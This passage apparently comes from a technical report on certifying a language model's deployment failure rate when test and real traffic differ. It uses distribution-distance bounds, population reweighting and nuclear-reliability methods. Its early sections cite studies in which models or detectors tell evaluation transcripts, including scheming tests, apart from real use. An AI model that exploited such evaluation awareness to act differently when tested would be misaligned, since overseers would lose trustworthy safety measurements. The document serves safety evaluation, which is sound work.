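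The AUC also gives a lower limit on the distance. Suppose we flag every transcript above some cutoff, and let u be the fraction of deployment transcripts flagged. The fraction of test transcripts flagged is then at most u + δ, and it can't exceed 1. The AUC is the area under the curve of one fraction against the other as the cutoff moves, so it is at most the area under the lower of u + δ and 1:

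AUC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2 = 1 − (1 − δ)²/2.

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era* (2025) gives the first inequality for detectors of AI-generated images. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states it as an equation for the best possible detector, but the equation holds only for some pairs of distributions. For two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, δ is 0.1 and the best possible AUC is 0.55, while the equation would give 0.595. The lower limit on δ is valid even when the equation fails.

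Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or deployment. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which the model carries out a task with tools. These AUCs imply distances of at least 0.42 and 0.68. Li and colleagues then tested twelve models on a newer collection of 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, which give lower limits on the distance from 0.31 to 0.53. Their deployment transcripts come from public sources and, as they point out, are unlikely to match any one company's traffic, so the limits apply to these collections, not to a particular product.

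An AUC gives a weaker lower bound on δ than a pair of flag rates at a good cutoff. The detector that flagged 99.99% of scheming tests and 5.38% of production conversations has an AUC of 0.973 if we treat its labels as scores of 1 and 0. That AUC alone implies only that δ is at least 0.77, while the two rates imply that it is at least 0.946. Researchers who publish an AUC could easily add both rates at one or two cutoffs.

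The AUC formula also applies when a judge sees one transcript of each kind and must say which is which, because no judge can succeed more often than the best possible AUC. Williams and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-5.4 this task with real and simulated endings to the same coding sessions. When another model simulated the tools without any extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time, so the two kinds were at least 0.52 apart on average. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool outputs and read-only access to network services, the judge made this mistake 49.5% of the time, which reduces the lower limit on the distance to 0.005.

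### When a classifier finds no difference

A result like 49.5% does not prove that the simulated and real endings are nearly the same, because a better classifier might still tell them apart. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the true distance δ as 1 − 2e*, where e* is the error rate of the best possible classifier on an even mix of the two groups. A classifier with error rate e on the same mix shows only that δ is at least 1 − 2e, which is lower than the true distance by twice the difference between e and e*. An upper limit on δ therefore requires a proof that no classifier could do much better than the one tested.

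The detector's error rate on an even mix of simulated and production conversations was about 49.87%. If a better classifier could lower the error to 45%, δ would be 0.10. A large distance is less plausible if many strong classifiers fail to separate the two kinds of conversation, but their failure doesn't provide a number for a certificate.

Michel and Näf give an example in which a standard classifier misses a real difference at the usual cutoff but detects it at a higher one. They generated two samples of data points with twelve measurements each, and in the second sample they shifted two measurements by three standard deviations in 1% of the points. The true distance is just under 0.01. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flagged 48.5% of the altered sample and 48.8% of the clean one. At a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 of 10,000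 points in the altered sample and 13 of 10,000 in the clean one, which is clear evidence of a difference. (Anyone who picks the cutoff after seeing the data needs a wider margin, which Michel and Näf supply.) In the example release, a difference of one prompt in 100 could raise the failure rate from the tolerated 0.5% to 1.5%.

In principle, a classifier can miss almost the entire distance. Suppose that every real conversation carries a long session number generated with a secret key, and every simulated one carries a random number of the same length. The key can generate only a tiny fraction of all such numbers, so δ is almost 1. Yet nobody without the key can tell the two groups apart, and neither can a language model, so the session numbers would hardly affect the model's failures. The additive bound must still hold for a model that fails on exactly the numbers the key generates. Ben-David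 and colleagues avoid this problem by using a distance that counts only the sets that a limited family of classifiers can pick out.

### Estimating the distance directly

For free text, a company cannot replace the classifier by counting how often each prompt occurs in two samples and computing half the summed absolute difference in frequencies. Two samples of 20,000 long prompts from the same source may have hardly any prompts in common, so the computed distance would be close to 1 even though the true distance is 0.

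In *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) worked out how many samples are needed to estimate the L₁ distance, which equals 2δ because it omits the factor of one half in total variation distance. With S possible outcomes, simple counting needs many more than S samples in the worst case. The best method needs on the order of S / ln S, because it gets about as much accuracy from n samples as counting gets from n × ln n.

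The saving doesn't help with text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words. Even if people might send only one in 10⁵⁰ of them, 10³⁰ prompts remain, and S / ln S is about 10²⁸. Collecting that many at ten million prompts a day would take around four billion billion years. Real traffic is more concentrated than the worst case, since many people send the same greeting, but most long prompts occur only once.

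Estimating δ is even harder for continuous data. Jiao and colleagues cite a proof that, for any method and any sample size, the estimate will be wrong by nearly 0.5 on average for some pairs of distributions. Always guessing 0.5 would have about the same worst-case error, because δ lies between 0 and 1.

Testing whether two distributions are equal takes fewer samples than estimating the distance between them. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur, 2019) lists the known results for testing. The number of samples grows as the square root of S if the company knows Q exactly, and as S to the power of two thirds if it has only samples from both sides. For a million possible outcomes, leaving out constants and the precision required, testing takes 1,000 samples in the first case and 10,000 in the second, while estimating the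 distance takes 72,000 (S / ln S).

An equality test can give an upper limit on δ. Suppose the company designs a test that rejects equality at least 95% of the time whenever δ is above 0.002. If the test accepts equality, the company may claim with 95% confidence that δ is at most 0.002. But by the formulas that Lam-Weil and colleagues list, the test would need around 60 million samples for a million possible outcomes, again leaving out constants.

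The test may also reject when the distance is too small to matter. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary equality tests guarantee nothing for distributions that are close but not identical, and a test mixture never matches real traffic exactly. The paper shows that reliably accepting a distance of, say, half the threshold brings the number of samples back up to the order of S / ln S.

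### Topics and embeddings

Sorting prompts into topics makes S small. With 1,000 topics and a million prompts from each side, counting the prompts in each topic would estimate the distance between the two sets of topic shares to within a few hundredths, even in the worst case. But this distance is only a lower limit on δ, because grouping can hide differences but not create them.

In the previous section's example of three prompts, recipes fell from 0.5 to 0.3 of traffic while questions about code and doses each gained 0.1. If the company puts recipes and doses into one topic, that topic goes from 0.7 to 0.6 and code goes from 0.3 to 0.4. The distance between topics is then 0.1, half the true distance, because the gain in doses offsets half the loss of recipes. Grouping prompts this way may hide the change that matters to a safety evaluation. If questions about medicines keep the same share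 of traffic but shift from headaches to overdoses, the topic shares don't change.

An upper limit has to include the changes within topics:

δ ≤ (distance between topic shares) + Σ over topics of (deployment share) × (distance within the topic).

The distances within topics are distances between distributions of free text, so the company faces the original problem again, once per topic.

Embeddings seem to offer a way round this. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real chat logs relied partly on embeddings, and Kaur checked the similarity scores with two measures of distance. One was the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one collection have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional views of the data. It was 0.014 to 0.020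 between the benchmarks and the chat logs, and 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks.

Kaur found that the benchmarks resemble real traffic poorly, although 0.014 would indicate a close resemblance if it were a total variation distance. It is a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability moves, whereas total variation distance counts only how much of it moves. If every user began to end prompts with two full stops instead of one, the embeddings would barely change and the Wasserstein distance would be close to 0, but δ could be close to 1.

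Distances measured between embeddings can give a lower limit on δ but not an upper one. If no two embeddings are more than 2 apart, as when all have length one, then moving a fraction δ of the probability produces an average move of at most 2δ. If Kaur's 0.014 is such an average, δ is at least 0.007. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions of the embeddings, also gives a lower limit with suitable scaling. Neither measure gives an upper limit because different prompts can have nearly identical embeddings, and a model may fail on one and not on the other.

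### Upper limits by construction

A company can know an upper limit on the distance if it builds the test set in a way that guarantees one. The 0.10 in the example release is such a limit, because it comes from fixed user populations sampled in known shares. The company still has to know the deployment shares, or at least bound them.

Another way is to start with real traffic and remove part of it. Williams and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business and programming products, and conversations with file attachments. Suppose that filters of this kind remove a fraction α of all traffic, and that the company draws its test prompts at random from what remains. If C is the distribution of the removed traffic, then

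P = (1 − α) × Q + α × C.

The distance between P and Q is therefore α times the distance between C and Q, as Michel and Näf note for mixtures in general. It is at most α, and it equals α if the filter removes every prompt of certain kinds, because C and Q then share no prompts. If the removed users send much the same prompts as everyone else, the distance can be far smaller.

Take an invented α of 0.3, and suppose that the remaining traffic has the example release's measured failure rate of 0.235%. The additive bound gives 0.235% + 30% = 30.235%. The mixture formula gives a slightly lower limit, because the model can fail on all of the removed traffic but on only 0.235% of the rest:

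0.7 × 0.235% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.16%.

The company now has a valid upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is 60 times the tolerated rate of 0.5%. To certify a failure rate of 0.5% without examining the removed traffic, the company could filter out at most about one conversation in 375.

Testing a random sample of the removed traffic would work better, if privacy rules allow it. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate for the remaining traffic is about 0.30%, so the overall failure rate stays below 0.5% as long as the model fails on at most 0.97% of the removed traffic. By the rule of three, about 310 randomly chosen removed conversations without a single failure would establish that at 95% confidence. Both limits would then hold together with at least 90% confidence. That result would lower the certified limit on the overall failure rate from about 30% to 0.5%, which testing more prompts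 from the remaining traffic could not do.

All of this concerns recorded traffic, but a certificate has to cover the traffic that arrives after release. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the test set to future traffic is at most α plus the distance from past traffic to future traffic. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, seasonal patterns and new tools among the reasons traffic changes. The recorded conversations also contain the previous model's replies, and users may respond differently to the new model. If traffic moves by 0.05 after the company collects its logs, the limit of 30.16% rises to 35.16%, and the logs provide no upper limit on how far traffic will move.

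## When only the shares of user populations change

The additive bound allows for any change in the prompts, including changes aimed at the model's weaknesses. Many real changes are narrower. For example, a company might launch its product in a new country or sign a contract with a large employer, so that one group of users grows while each group keeps sending the same kinds of prompts. If the company can recognise the groups, it can replace the additive bound with much tighter limits, and sometimes with a direct estimate.

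Let D_k be the distribution of prompts from population k, and r_k the model's failure rate on it. The two mixtures are

Q = q₁D₁ + q₂D₂ + … and P = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + …

We assume that each D_k is the same in evaluation and deployment. If behaviour also doesn't change, each r_k stays the same and only the shares differ.

### The distance between the shares

The share distance, s, is the total variation distance between the two lists of shares. In the example release it is 0.10, because English chat loses a tenth of the traffic to speakers of low-resource languages. The distance between the prompts, δ, can't be larger than s. To see why, take any set A of prompts and write

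P(A) − Q(A) = Σ (p_k − q_k) × D_k(A).

Populations that lost share add zero or less to this sum, so dropping them cannot lower it. For populations that gained share, D_k(A) is at most 1, so the remaining terms add up to at most the total gain in share, s. This bound holds for every set A, including the one with the largest gap.

If populations share some prompts, δ can be smaller than s. In the example only two shares change, so δ is exactly 0.10 times the distance between those two populations' prompts. If a third of the messages from speakers of low-resource languages were greetings that English chat users send just as often, and the two populations shared no other prompts, δ would be 0.067.

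To use s as an upper limit on δ, the company has to know the deployment shares. It can estimate each share to within about a hundredth by sorting 10,000 random conversations by population, as long as the sorting is accurate. Accurate sorting is a reasonable expectation for languages, but much less so for people in distress, because many of them never say they are.

### The gap between the best and worst populations

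The failure rate changes by Σ (p_k − q_k) × r_k. The populations that grow gain a total share of s, and the others lose the same amount. The new traffic fails at most as often as the worst population does, and the lost traffic failed at least as often as the best one. Therefore

R(P) ≤ R(Q) + s × (r_worst − r_best).

This is the range bound. In the example it gives

0.235% + 0.10 × (2.0% − 0.1%) = 0.425%,

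which is exactly the deployment failure rate. The bound is exact here because traffic moved from a population with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest. If the same tenth had gone to people in distress, the failure rate would have been only 0.275%, and the bound would still have been 0.425%.

The additive bound assumes a gap of 100 percentage points between the pass rates of the worst and best user populations. The measured gap is 1.9 points, so the allowance for the shift falls from 10 points to 0.19.

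To use the range bound, a company needs only a limit on how much share will move in total, not a forecast of which populations will grow. Even without that limit, the deployment failure rate can't exceed 2.0%, the highest of the four populations' rates, because it is an average of them. That is low enough for a company that tolerates a failure rate of 5%, but not for one that tolerates 0.5%.

### Reweighting

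If the company knows the deployment shares, it can estimate the deployment failure rate without using the total variation distance. It multiplies each population's measured failure rate by that population's deployment share and adds up the results, which gives the 0.425% calculated for the opening example. Survey statisticians do the same when a poll has reached too few young people.

That calculation took the four measured rates as exact. With n_k test prompts from population k, the standard error of the reweighted estimate is

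√( Σ p_k² × r_k(1 − r_k) / n_k ),

which comes to 0.07 percentage points. The standard error for the original mixture is half that, about 0.034 points. Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because it leans more heavily on the 1,000 prompts in low-resource languages, which are 5% of the test and contribute 88% of the variance.

Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.54%. A company that tolerates 0.5% would just miss its target, although its best estimate is below 0.5%. A more cautious method avoids the normal approximation by computing an exact 98.75% upper limit for each of the four populations and weighting these limits by the deployment shares. This gives a limit of about 0.74%, which holds with at least 95% confidence because the four chances of error add up to at most 5%. Either limit could serve as a certificate for some purposes, but 10.3% probably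 could not.

### When only the overall pass rate is known

An outsider often has a single pass rate for the whole test. If the shares are known but the results for each population are missing, the largest density ratio still gives a limit. The ratios p_k/q_k in the example are 0.83 for English chat, 1 for developers, 3 for speakers of low-resource languages and 1 for people in distress. No population is more than three times as common in deployment as in the test, so

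R(P) = Σ (p_k/q_k) × q_k r_k ≤ 3 × Σ q_k r_k = 3 × R(Q) = 0.705%.

This limit can't be lowered without more information. If all 47 failures had come from the 1,000 prompts in low-resource languages, that population's failure rate would have been 4.7%, and at its deployment share of 0.15 the overall rate would have been exactly 0.705%. Replacing the measured rate with the 95% limit on R(Q), about 0.30%, raises the cap to 0.90%.

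The cap multiplies the failure rate, so it stays useful when failures are rare. If the model had passed all 20,000 prompts, the cap would have been 0.045%, compared with 10% for the additive bound.

### Nuclear protection software

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Such a system has to respond to several classes of demand, each a type of plant incident, and nobody knows exactly how common each will be. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what can be concluded from a test with no failures when the share of each class in operation differs from its share in the test.

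Suppose engineers run n_i tests of class i, N in total, and the software passes them all. If its true failure rate on class i is r_i, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r₁)^n₁ × (1 − r₂)^n₂ × … ≤ e^−(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …).

At 95% confidence, the engineers must allow for any set of failure rates that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. All of these satisfy

n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

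The right-hand side works like a budget. Raising r_i uses the budget at a rate of n_i and raises the operational failure rate by p_i, so the worst case spends everything on the class with the largest p_i/n_i. That gives the limit

3 × (largest p_i/n_i) = (3/N) × (largest p_i/q_i).

The first factor on the right is the rule of three, and the second is the largest density ratio. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, but the ratio stays the same.

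Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes of demand. In operation, a tenth of all demands moves from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Tests | Share in testing | Share in operation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

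If deployment traffic had matched the test, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would have been 0.1%. With the changed shares, the formula gives a limit of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. The exact figure can be checked by hand, since six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, and 39% of a 0.102 share is 4.0%.

The share distance is 0.10, so the additive bound is 10.1%. It is higher because it assumes that class 3 always fails, and six tests without a failure are enough to rule that out.

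The formula can also be read as an instruction to discard tests until the mix of those remaining matches operation. With only six tests of class 3, engineers could keep about 59 of the 3,000, and 59 clean tests give a limit of 5.1%. Other engineers had already suggested discarding tests in this way, and Bishop and Povyakalo justified it. They also found that an older formula, based on the squares of the shares, gives a limit well under 1% in this example, which is far lower than the tests support.

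Only 300 extra clean tests of class 3 are needed to return the limit for this shift to 0.1%. Engineers who don't know which class will grow are less well protected, because a gain of 0.10 in class 1, which has 234 tests, would then raise the limit to about 0.23% (the published table has 0.22%). Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the limit at 0.1% whichever class grows.

The ratio formula can also be too pessimistic. Bishop and Povyakalo warn that the limit might rise a hundredfold if a class with an estimated share of one in a million could be as common as one in 10,000. But a test of 3,000 demands would include none from such a class, and the class can't add more to the failure rate than its own share, so the limit would rise from 0.1% to only 0.11%. The ratio is a good guide when the worst class has at least three tests (five at 99% confidence). With fewer tests, the additive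 reasoning is better.

Nuclear engineers who see a failure correct the software and restart the test, so their theory covers only test records with no failures. AI companies, however, release models with known failures. The density ratio still multiplies the failure rate for these models, as it did in the example release, but extra tests of a weak population now reveal failures as well as reducing uncertainty.

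### Allocating tests when shares are uncertain

A test that copies the expected mixture spends most of its prompts on large, safe populations, about which the company already knows enough. If the aim is a precise reweighted estimate, the best number of prompts for each population is proportional to p_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. For the example release this means

- 6,100 prompts from English chat instead of 12,000
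- 3,050 from developers instead of 5,000
- 8,100 from speakers of low-resource languages instead of 1,000
- 2,700 from people in distress instead of 2,000.

The standard error falls from 0.07 to 0.037 points. If the measured failure rates stayed the same, the approximate 95% limit would fall from 0.54% to 0.49%, and the company could certify its target of 0.5% with the same number of prompts. To plan such a test, the company would need rough estimates of the failure rates, which it could get from a pilot study or the previous model.

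When the deployment shares are uncertain, the company can use a rule from Bishop and Povyakalo and add N × Δ tests of any population whose share might rise by Δ. In the example, the share of speakers of low-resource languages might rise by 0.10, so the company would add 2,000 prompts for that population. This would lower the standard error to about 0.045 points.

A company may know only that no population's share will exceed p_max. To certify a target failure rate t from tests with no failures, it then needs 3 × p_max / t prompts from each population. With a target of 0.5% and a maximum share of 0.6, that is 360 prompts per population, or 1,440 for all four. The model in the example would fail about seven of the 360 prompts in low-resource languages, so it would not qualify. This is the correct result, because at a share of 0.6 that population alone would bring the overall failure rate to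 1.2%.

A test that spreads its runs more evenly is less sensitive to later changes in use. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed this for the code inside a program. In one example, a program splits into two branches of equal length. The limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold if testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users later split evenly between the two. It doesn't rise at all if testers split runs evenly and users then favour one branch 99 to 1. Bishop averages over where a fault might be, so this is a weaker guarantee than the worst-case limits above, and Bishop doubts that real programs allow a perfectly even test. An even test is easier to arrange across user populations, because a company can choose how many prompts to draw from each.

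The certificate can also set a condition on uncertain shares. In the example, each 1% of traffic that moves from English chat to low-resource languages adds 0.019 percentage points to the failure rate. Ignoring sampling error, the rate reaches 0.5% when the low-resource share reaches 0.19. The company could certify the release as long as that share stays below 0.19 and the other two hold steady, and monitor the shares after release. Counting languages in live traffic is much easier than finding one unsafe response in several hundred.

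### How much failure rates differ between populations

The range bound loosens as the gap between populations grows, and measured gaps vary widely. Early studies found large ones. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate against one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content, even when users had no bad intent.

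For the largest companies' models, most of that gap has since closed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 test with 13 newer models in ten languages, collecting 81,900 responses. The models gave unsafe responses to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap varied widely between models. It was −0.2 points for GPT-5.2 and −0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, but +8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and +17.4 for the small open model Llama 3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but they list Gemini 3 Pro at +2.8.

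A second test of Llama 3.1-8B had a similar result. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to 375 translations of them into five other languages. Software translated the prompts and graded the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, and zero unsafe responses to 75 prompts is compatible with an English failure rate of up to 3.9%. Still, an English-only test would have shown no sign of a problem.

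Anthropic's system cards allow a direct calculation. In February 2026, Anthropic published results by language for harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. The table below converts some of these results to failure rates.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 1.40% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.81% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 2.66% |
| French | 0.28% | 1.54% |
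| Korean | 0.28% | 2.91% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 1.96% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 2.08% |

Claude Opus 4.6's failure rates in its worst and best languages differ by 0.76 percentage points. If a tenth of such requests moved between languages, the overall failure rate would rise by at most 0.08 points, from 0.36% to about 0.44%. Under the additive bound, it could reach 10.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap is 1.51 points, so the same shift could add up to 0.15 points. These figures leave out sampling error because the results by language are reported without margins of error.

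English was the worst language for Claude Opus 4.6 and the best for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company can't assume that the weakest population stays the same from one model to the next, or that English is always a safe benchmark. The ranking also depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English and 1.09% in Arabic, so a shift from English towards Arabic would raise this failure rate while lowering the one on which English ranked worst.

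The main single-turn results in the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 pool the seven languages into one rate, so a reader who knew the language shares could apply only the density-ratio cap. Separate failure rates by topic would probably explain more than separate rates by language. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to harmful requests 1.7 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs.

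Failure rates can differ even more when the failure is a wrong answer instead of a harmful instruction. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched medical questions in English and Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in West Africa. Five were small models that run on ordinary computers, and their answers were harmful in 5% of English cases. In Hausa, 38% were harmful by the raters' original judgements, and 25% after the researchers set a rule for when an unintelligible reply counts as harm. The sixth, a frontier model, gave no harmful answers in either language.

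The study is small, with 128 answers, and its two raters often disagreed about harm. It included only twelve questions in Hausa, so although the frontier model had no failures on them, that result rules out, at best, failure rates above 22%. But the small models' gap between English and Hausa is too large to be explained by chance, and it matters for the range bound. At a gap of 20 points, moving a tenth of the traffic from English to Hausa would add two points to the failure rate.

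### When prompts change within a population

The company chooses how to define a population, and one population can include very different users. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, compared models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the rate of safe responses varied by more than 17 points across the languages. A company that treated speakers of all 12 as one population would miss those differences.

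Suppose 900 of the 1,000 prompts in low-resource languages in the example release were in Khmer, with 2 failures, and 100 were in Yoruba, with 18. The table would still show 20 failures in 1,000. Now suppose all the growth after release comes from Yoruba speakers, whose share of traffic rises from 0.005 to 0.105. The model fails on 18% of their prompts, so the deployment failure rate is 2.0%. Reweighting the original four populations would still give 0.425%.

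To cover such changes, let t_k be the total variation distance between population k's prompts in the test and in deployment. By the additive bound, the failure rate on that population rises by at most t_k, so

R(P) ≤ Σ p_k r_k + Σ p_k t_k.

The first sum is the reweighted estimate, and the second is the amount that changes within populations add to the limit. In the example, Yoruba goes from 10% to 70% of the low-resource prompts, so t_k is 0.6 for this population and the second sum is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9 points. The limit is then 9.4%, nearly as bad as the original additive bound. For the limit to stay below 0.5%, the second sum could be at most 0.00075, so no more than about one deployment prompt in 1,300 could differ from what its population sent in the test.

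Splitting the population works better. If the company counts Khmer and Yoruba speakers separately, the change within a population becomes a change in shares, and reweighting gives the correct 2.0%. But the overall estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, because the Yoruba failure rate is based on only 100 prompts. Finer splits let the company assume less about each population, but they also make each failure rate harder to estimate precisely. The practical solution is to split where failure rates are likely to differ and test the small groups more heavily.

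Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, compared the two kinds of change using small classifiers trained on six real datasets. They calculated an upper limit on the error after a shift of a given size, among distributions that met a fairness condition. They measured the size of the shift by Hellinger distance instead of total variation distance. They then generated 30,000 shifted distributions and measured the actual errors. When only the shares of the groups could change, the limit was usually close to the worst error they found. When the data within each group could change too, the limit was still informative but looser, because their method for bounding the error within each group isn't guaranteed to give a tight bound. Their datasets have a few fixed columns and two values for each group label, so free text would be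 harder, but the contrast is the same as in the example.

### Populations missing from the test

If a population has no prompts in the test, its density ratio is infinite, and the test puts no limit on its failure rate. Its failures can still add no more than its share of traffic. Suppose that a fifth population makes up 1% of deployment traffic in the example release and the other four shrink in proportion. The limit is then

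0.99 × 0.425% + 1% = 1.42%.

The company would meet its 0.5% target only if the missing population made up less than about 0.075% of traffic, or one prompt in 1,300.

Published tests leave out many user populations, including speakers of every language outside the seven that Anthropic uses in its main tests of harmful requests. Llama 3.1-8B passed all 75 English prompts, and that result shows why it is risky to assume that an untested group resembles a tested one.

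As with filtered traffic, testing a small random sample removes most of the problem. If the model passed all 300 prompts drawn independently from the missing population, the company could say with 95% confidence that this 1% of traffic adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

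## Other distances and which suit rare failures

In the example release, knowing the user populations' shares lowers the limit on the deployment failure rate from 10.235% to 0.705%, even if each population's failure rate is unknown. The total variation distance measures how much traffic changed but not how common the new traffic already was in the test. For rare failures, how common it was matters more, and several other measures of difference capture this.

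### The exact worst case

Suppose a company knows P and Q completely but knows only one thing about the model, its failure rate ε in testing. The highest deployment failure rate that fits these facts is

the largest P(A) over all sets of prompts A with Q(A) ≤ ε.

Here A is the set of prompts on which the model fails. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for hypothesis tests. In this setting, the test is a detector that reads one prompt and flags it if it appears to come from deployment. If the detector may wrongly flag at most a fraction ε of test prompts, it catches the most deployment prompts by flagging those with the highest density ratio P(x)/Q(x). The worst possible model fails on exactly the prompts that the best detector would flag.

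The limit is the failure rate under P when the prompts with the highest density ratios fail, taken in order until the failure rate under Q reaches ε. The last prompt may fail only part of the time.

In the example release, prompts in low-resource languages have the highest ratio, 3, and make up 5% of the test. The measured failure rate is 0.235%, so all the failures could be among those prompts, and the worst case equals the density-ratio cap of 0.705%. The failure rate can't reach the additive bound of 10.235% if the shares are right and each population keeps sending the same prompts.

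Once the model fails on all the low-resource prompts, any further failures must fall on developers or people in distress, whose ratio is 1. The worst case is therefore 3ε for failure rates up to 5%, and ε + 0.10 for rates from 5% to 40%. The additive bound is exact in that second range. For example, a model that refuses 20% of harmless requests in testing could refuse 30% in deployment. At a failure rate of 0.235%, the additive bound is about 15 times too high.

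*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) studies the full curve of worst cases, one for each ε, and calls the total variation inequality a "rough constraint" by comparison. But computing the full curve requires the density ratio of every prompt. A company that can't get those ratios needs a summary that keeps more of the curve than δ does.

### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

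χ² = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x) − 1]² = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x).

Dividing by Q(x) gives an increase in the share of a rare kind of prompt more weight than an equal increase in the share of a common kind.

1. The change in the failure rate is R(P) − R(Q) = Σ [h(x) − ε] × [P(x) − Q(x)]. Subtracting ε from h(x) makes no difference, because the second bracket sums to zero.
2. Multiply the first bracket by √Q(x) and divide the second by it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of squares, then gives R(P) − R(Q) ≤ √(Σ Q(x)[h(x) − ε]²) × √χ².
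3. The first square root contains the variance of h under Q. Since h lies between 0 and 1 and averages ε, its variance is at most ε(1 − ε).

The result is

R(P) ≤ ε + √(χ² × ε(1 − ε)).

In the example only two shares change, so χ² = 0.10²/0.60 + 0.10²/0.05 = 0.217. English chat contributes 0.017 of this and low-resource languages contribute 0.2, although both shares moved by the same amount. The bound is

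0.235% + √(0.217 × 0.00235 × 0.99765) = 2.5%.

That is a quarter of the additive bound but still five times the tolerated 0.5%. No tighter bound follows from χ² and ε alone, because a deployment reaches this one when every failing prompt becomes 10.6 times as common and the other prompts become slightly rarer. In the example no prompt becomes more than three times as common, but that limit can't be inferred from χ².

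### Hellinger distance and Rényi divergence

The Hellinger distance H runs from 0 to 1, like total variation, and compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H² = ½ × Σ [√P(x) − √Q(x)]² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used it to certify image classifiers. Their theorem needs the average and the variance of the model's loss on the original data and an upper limit on the loss, but nothing about the model's internals. For pass/fail grades it simplifies to

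R(P) ≤ ε + w(1 − 2ε) + 2√(w(1 − w) × ε(1 − ε)), where w = H²(2 − H²).

The theorem also requires H² ≤ 1 − √ε, because at larger distances the model could fail on every deployment prompt. In the example H² is 0.0157, far below the limit of 0.95, and the bound is 5.0%.

If the model never fails in testing, the formula reduces to w, which is 3.1% here. So this bound, like the additive one, has a floor, which is about twice H² when H is small. Weber and colleagues certified large classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Mistakes are common enough there that a floor of a few percentage points matters less.

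A company that knows only δ can't get a tighter bound than the additive one by converting δ into a Hellinger distance, H. Kang and colleagues give H² ≤ δ ≤ √2 × H, so when δ = 0.10, H² could be as high as 0.10, which would make the Hellinger bound 23%. The company has to calculate H from the probabilities themselves.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, give a whole family of bounds, one for each number α above 1. Define

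d_α = [Σ P(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1)]^(1/(α−1)).

Then R(P) ≤ (d_α × ε)^((α−1)/α). The proof is the same as for chi-squared, but uses Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz. Raising α gives more weight to the prompts with the highest density ratios. At α = 2, d_α is 1 + χ². As α goes to infinity, d_α approaches the largest density ratio and the exponent approaches 1, which gives the cap of 3ε from the population shares. For the example release, the bound is 5.3% at α = 2, 1.3% at α = 5, 0.96% at α = 10 and 0.705% in the limit.

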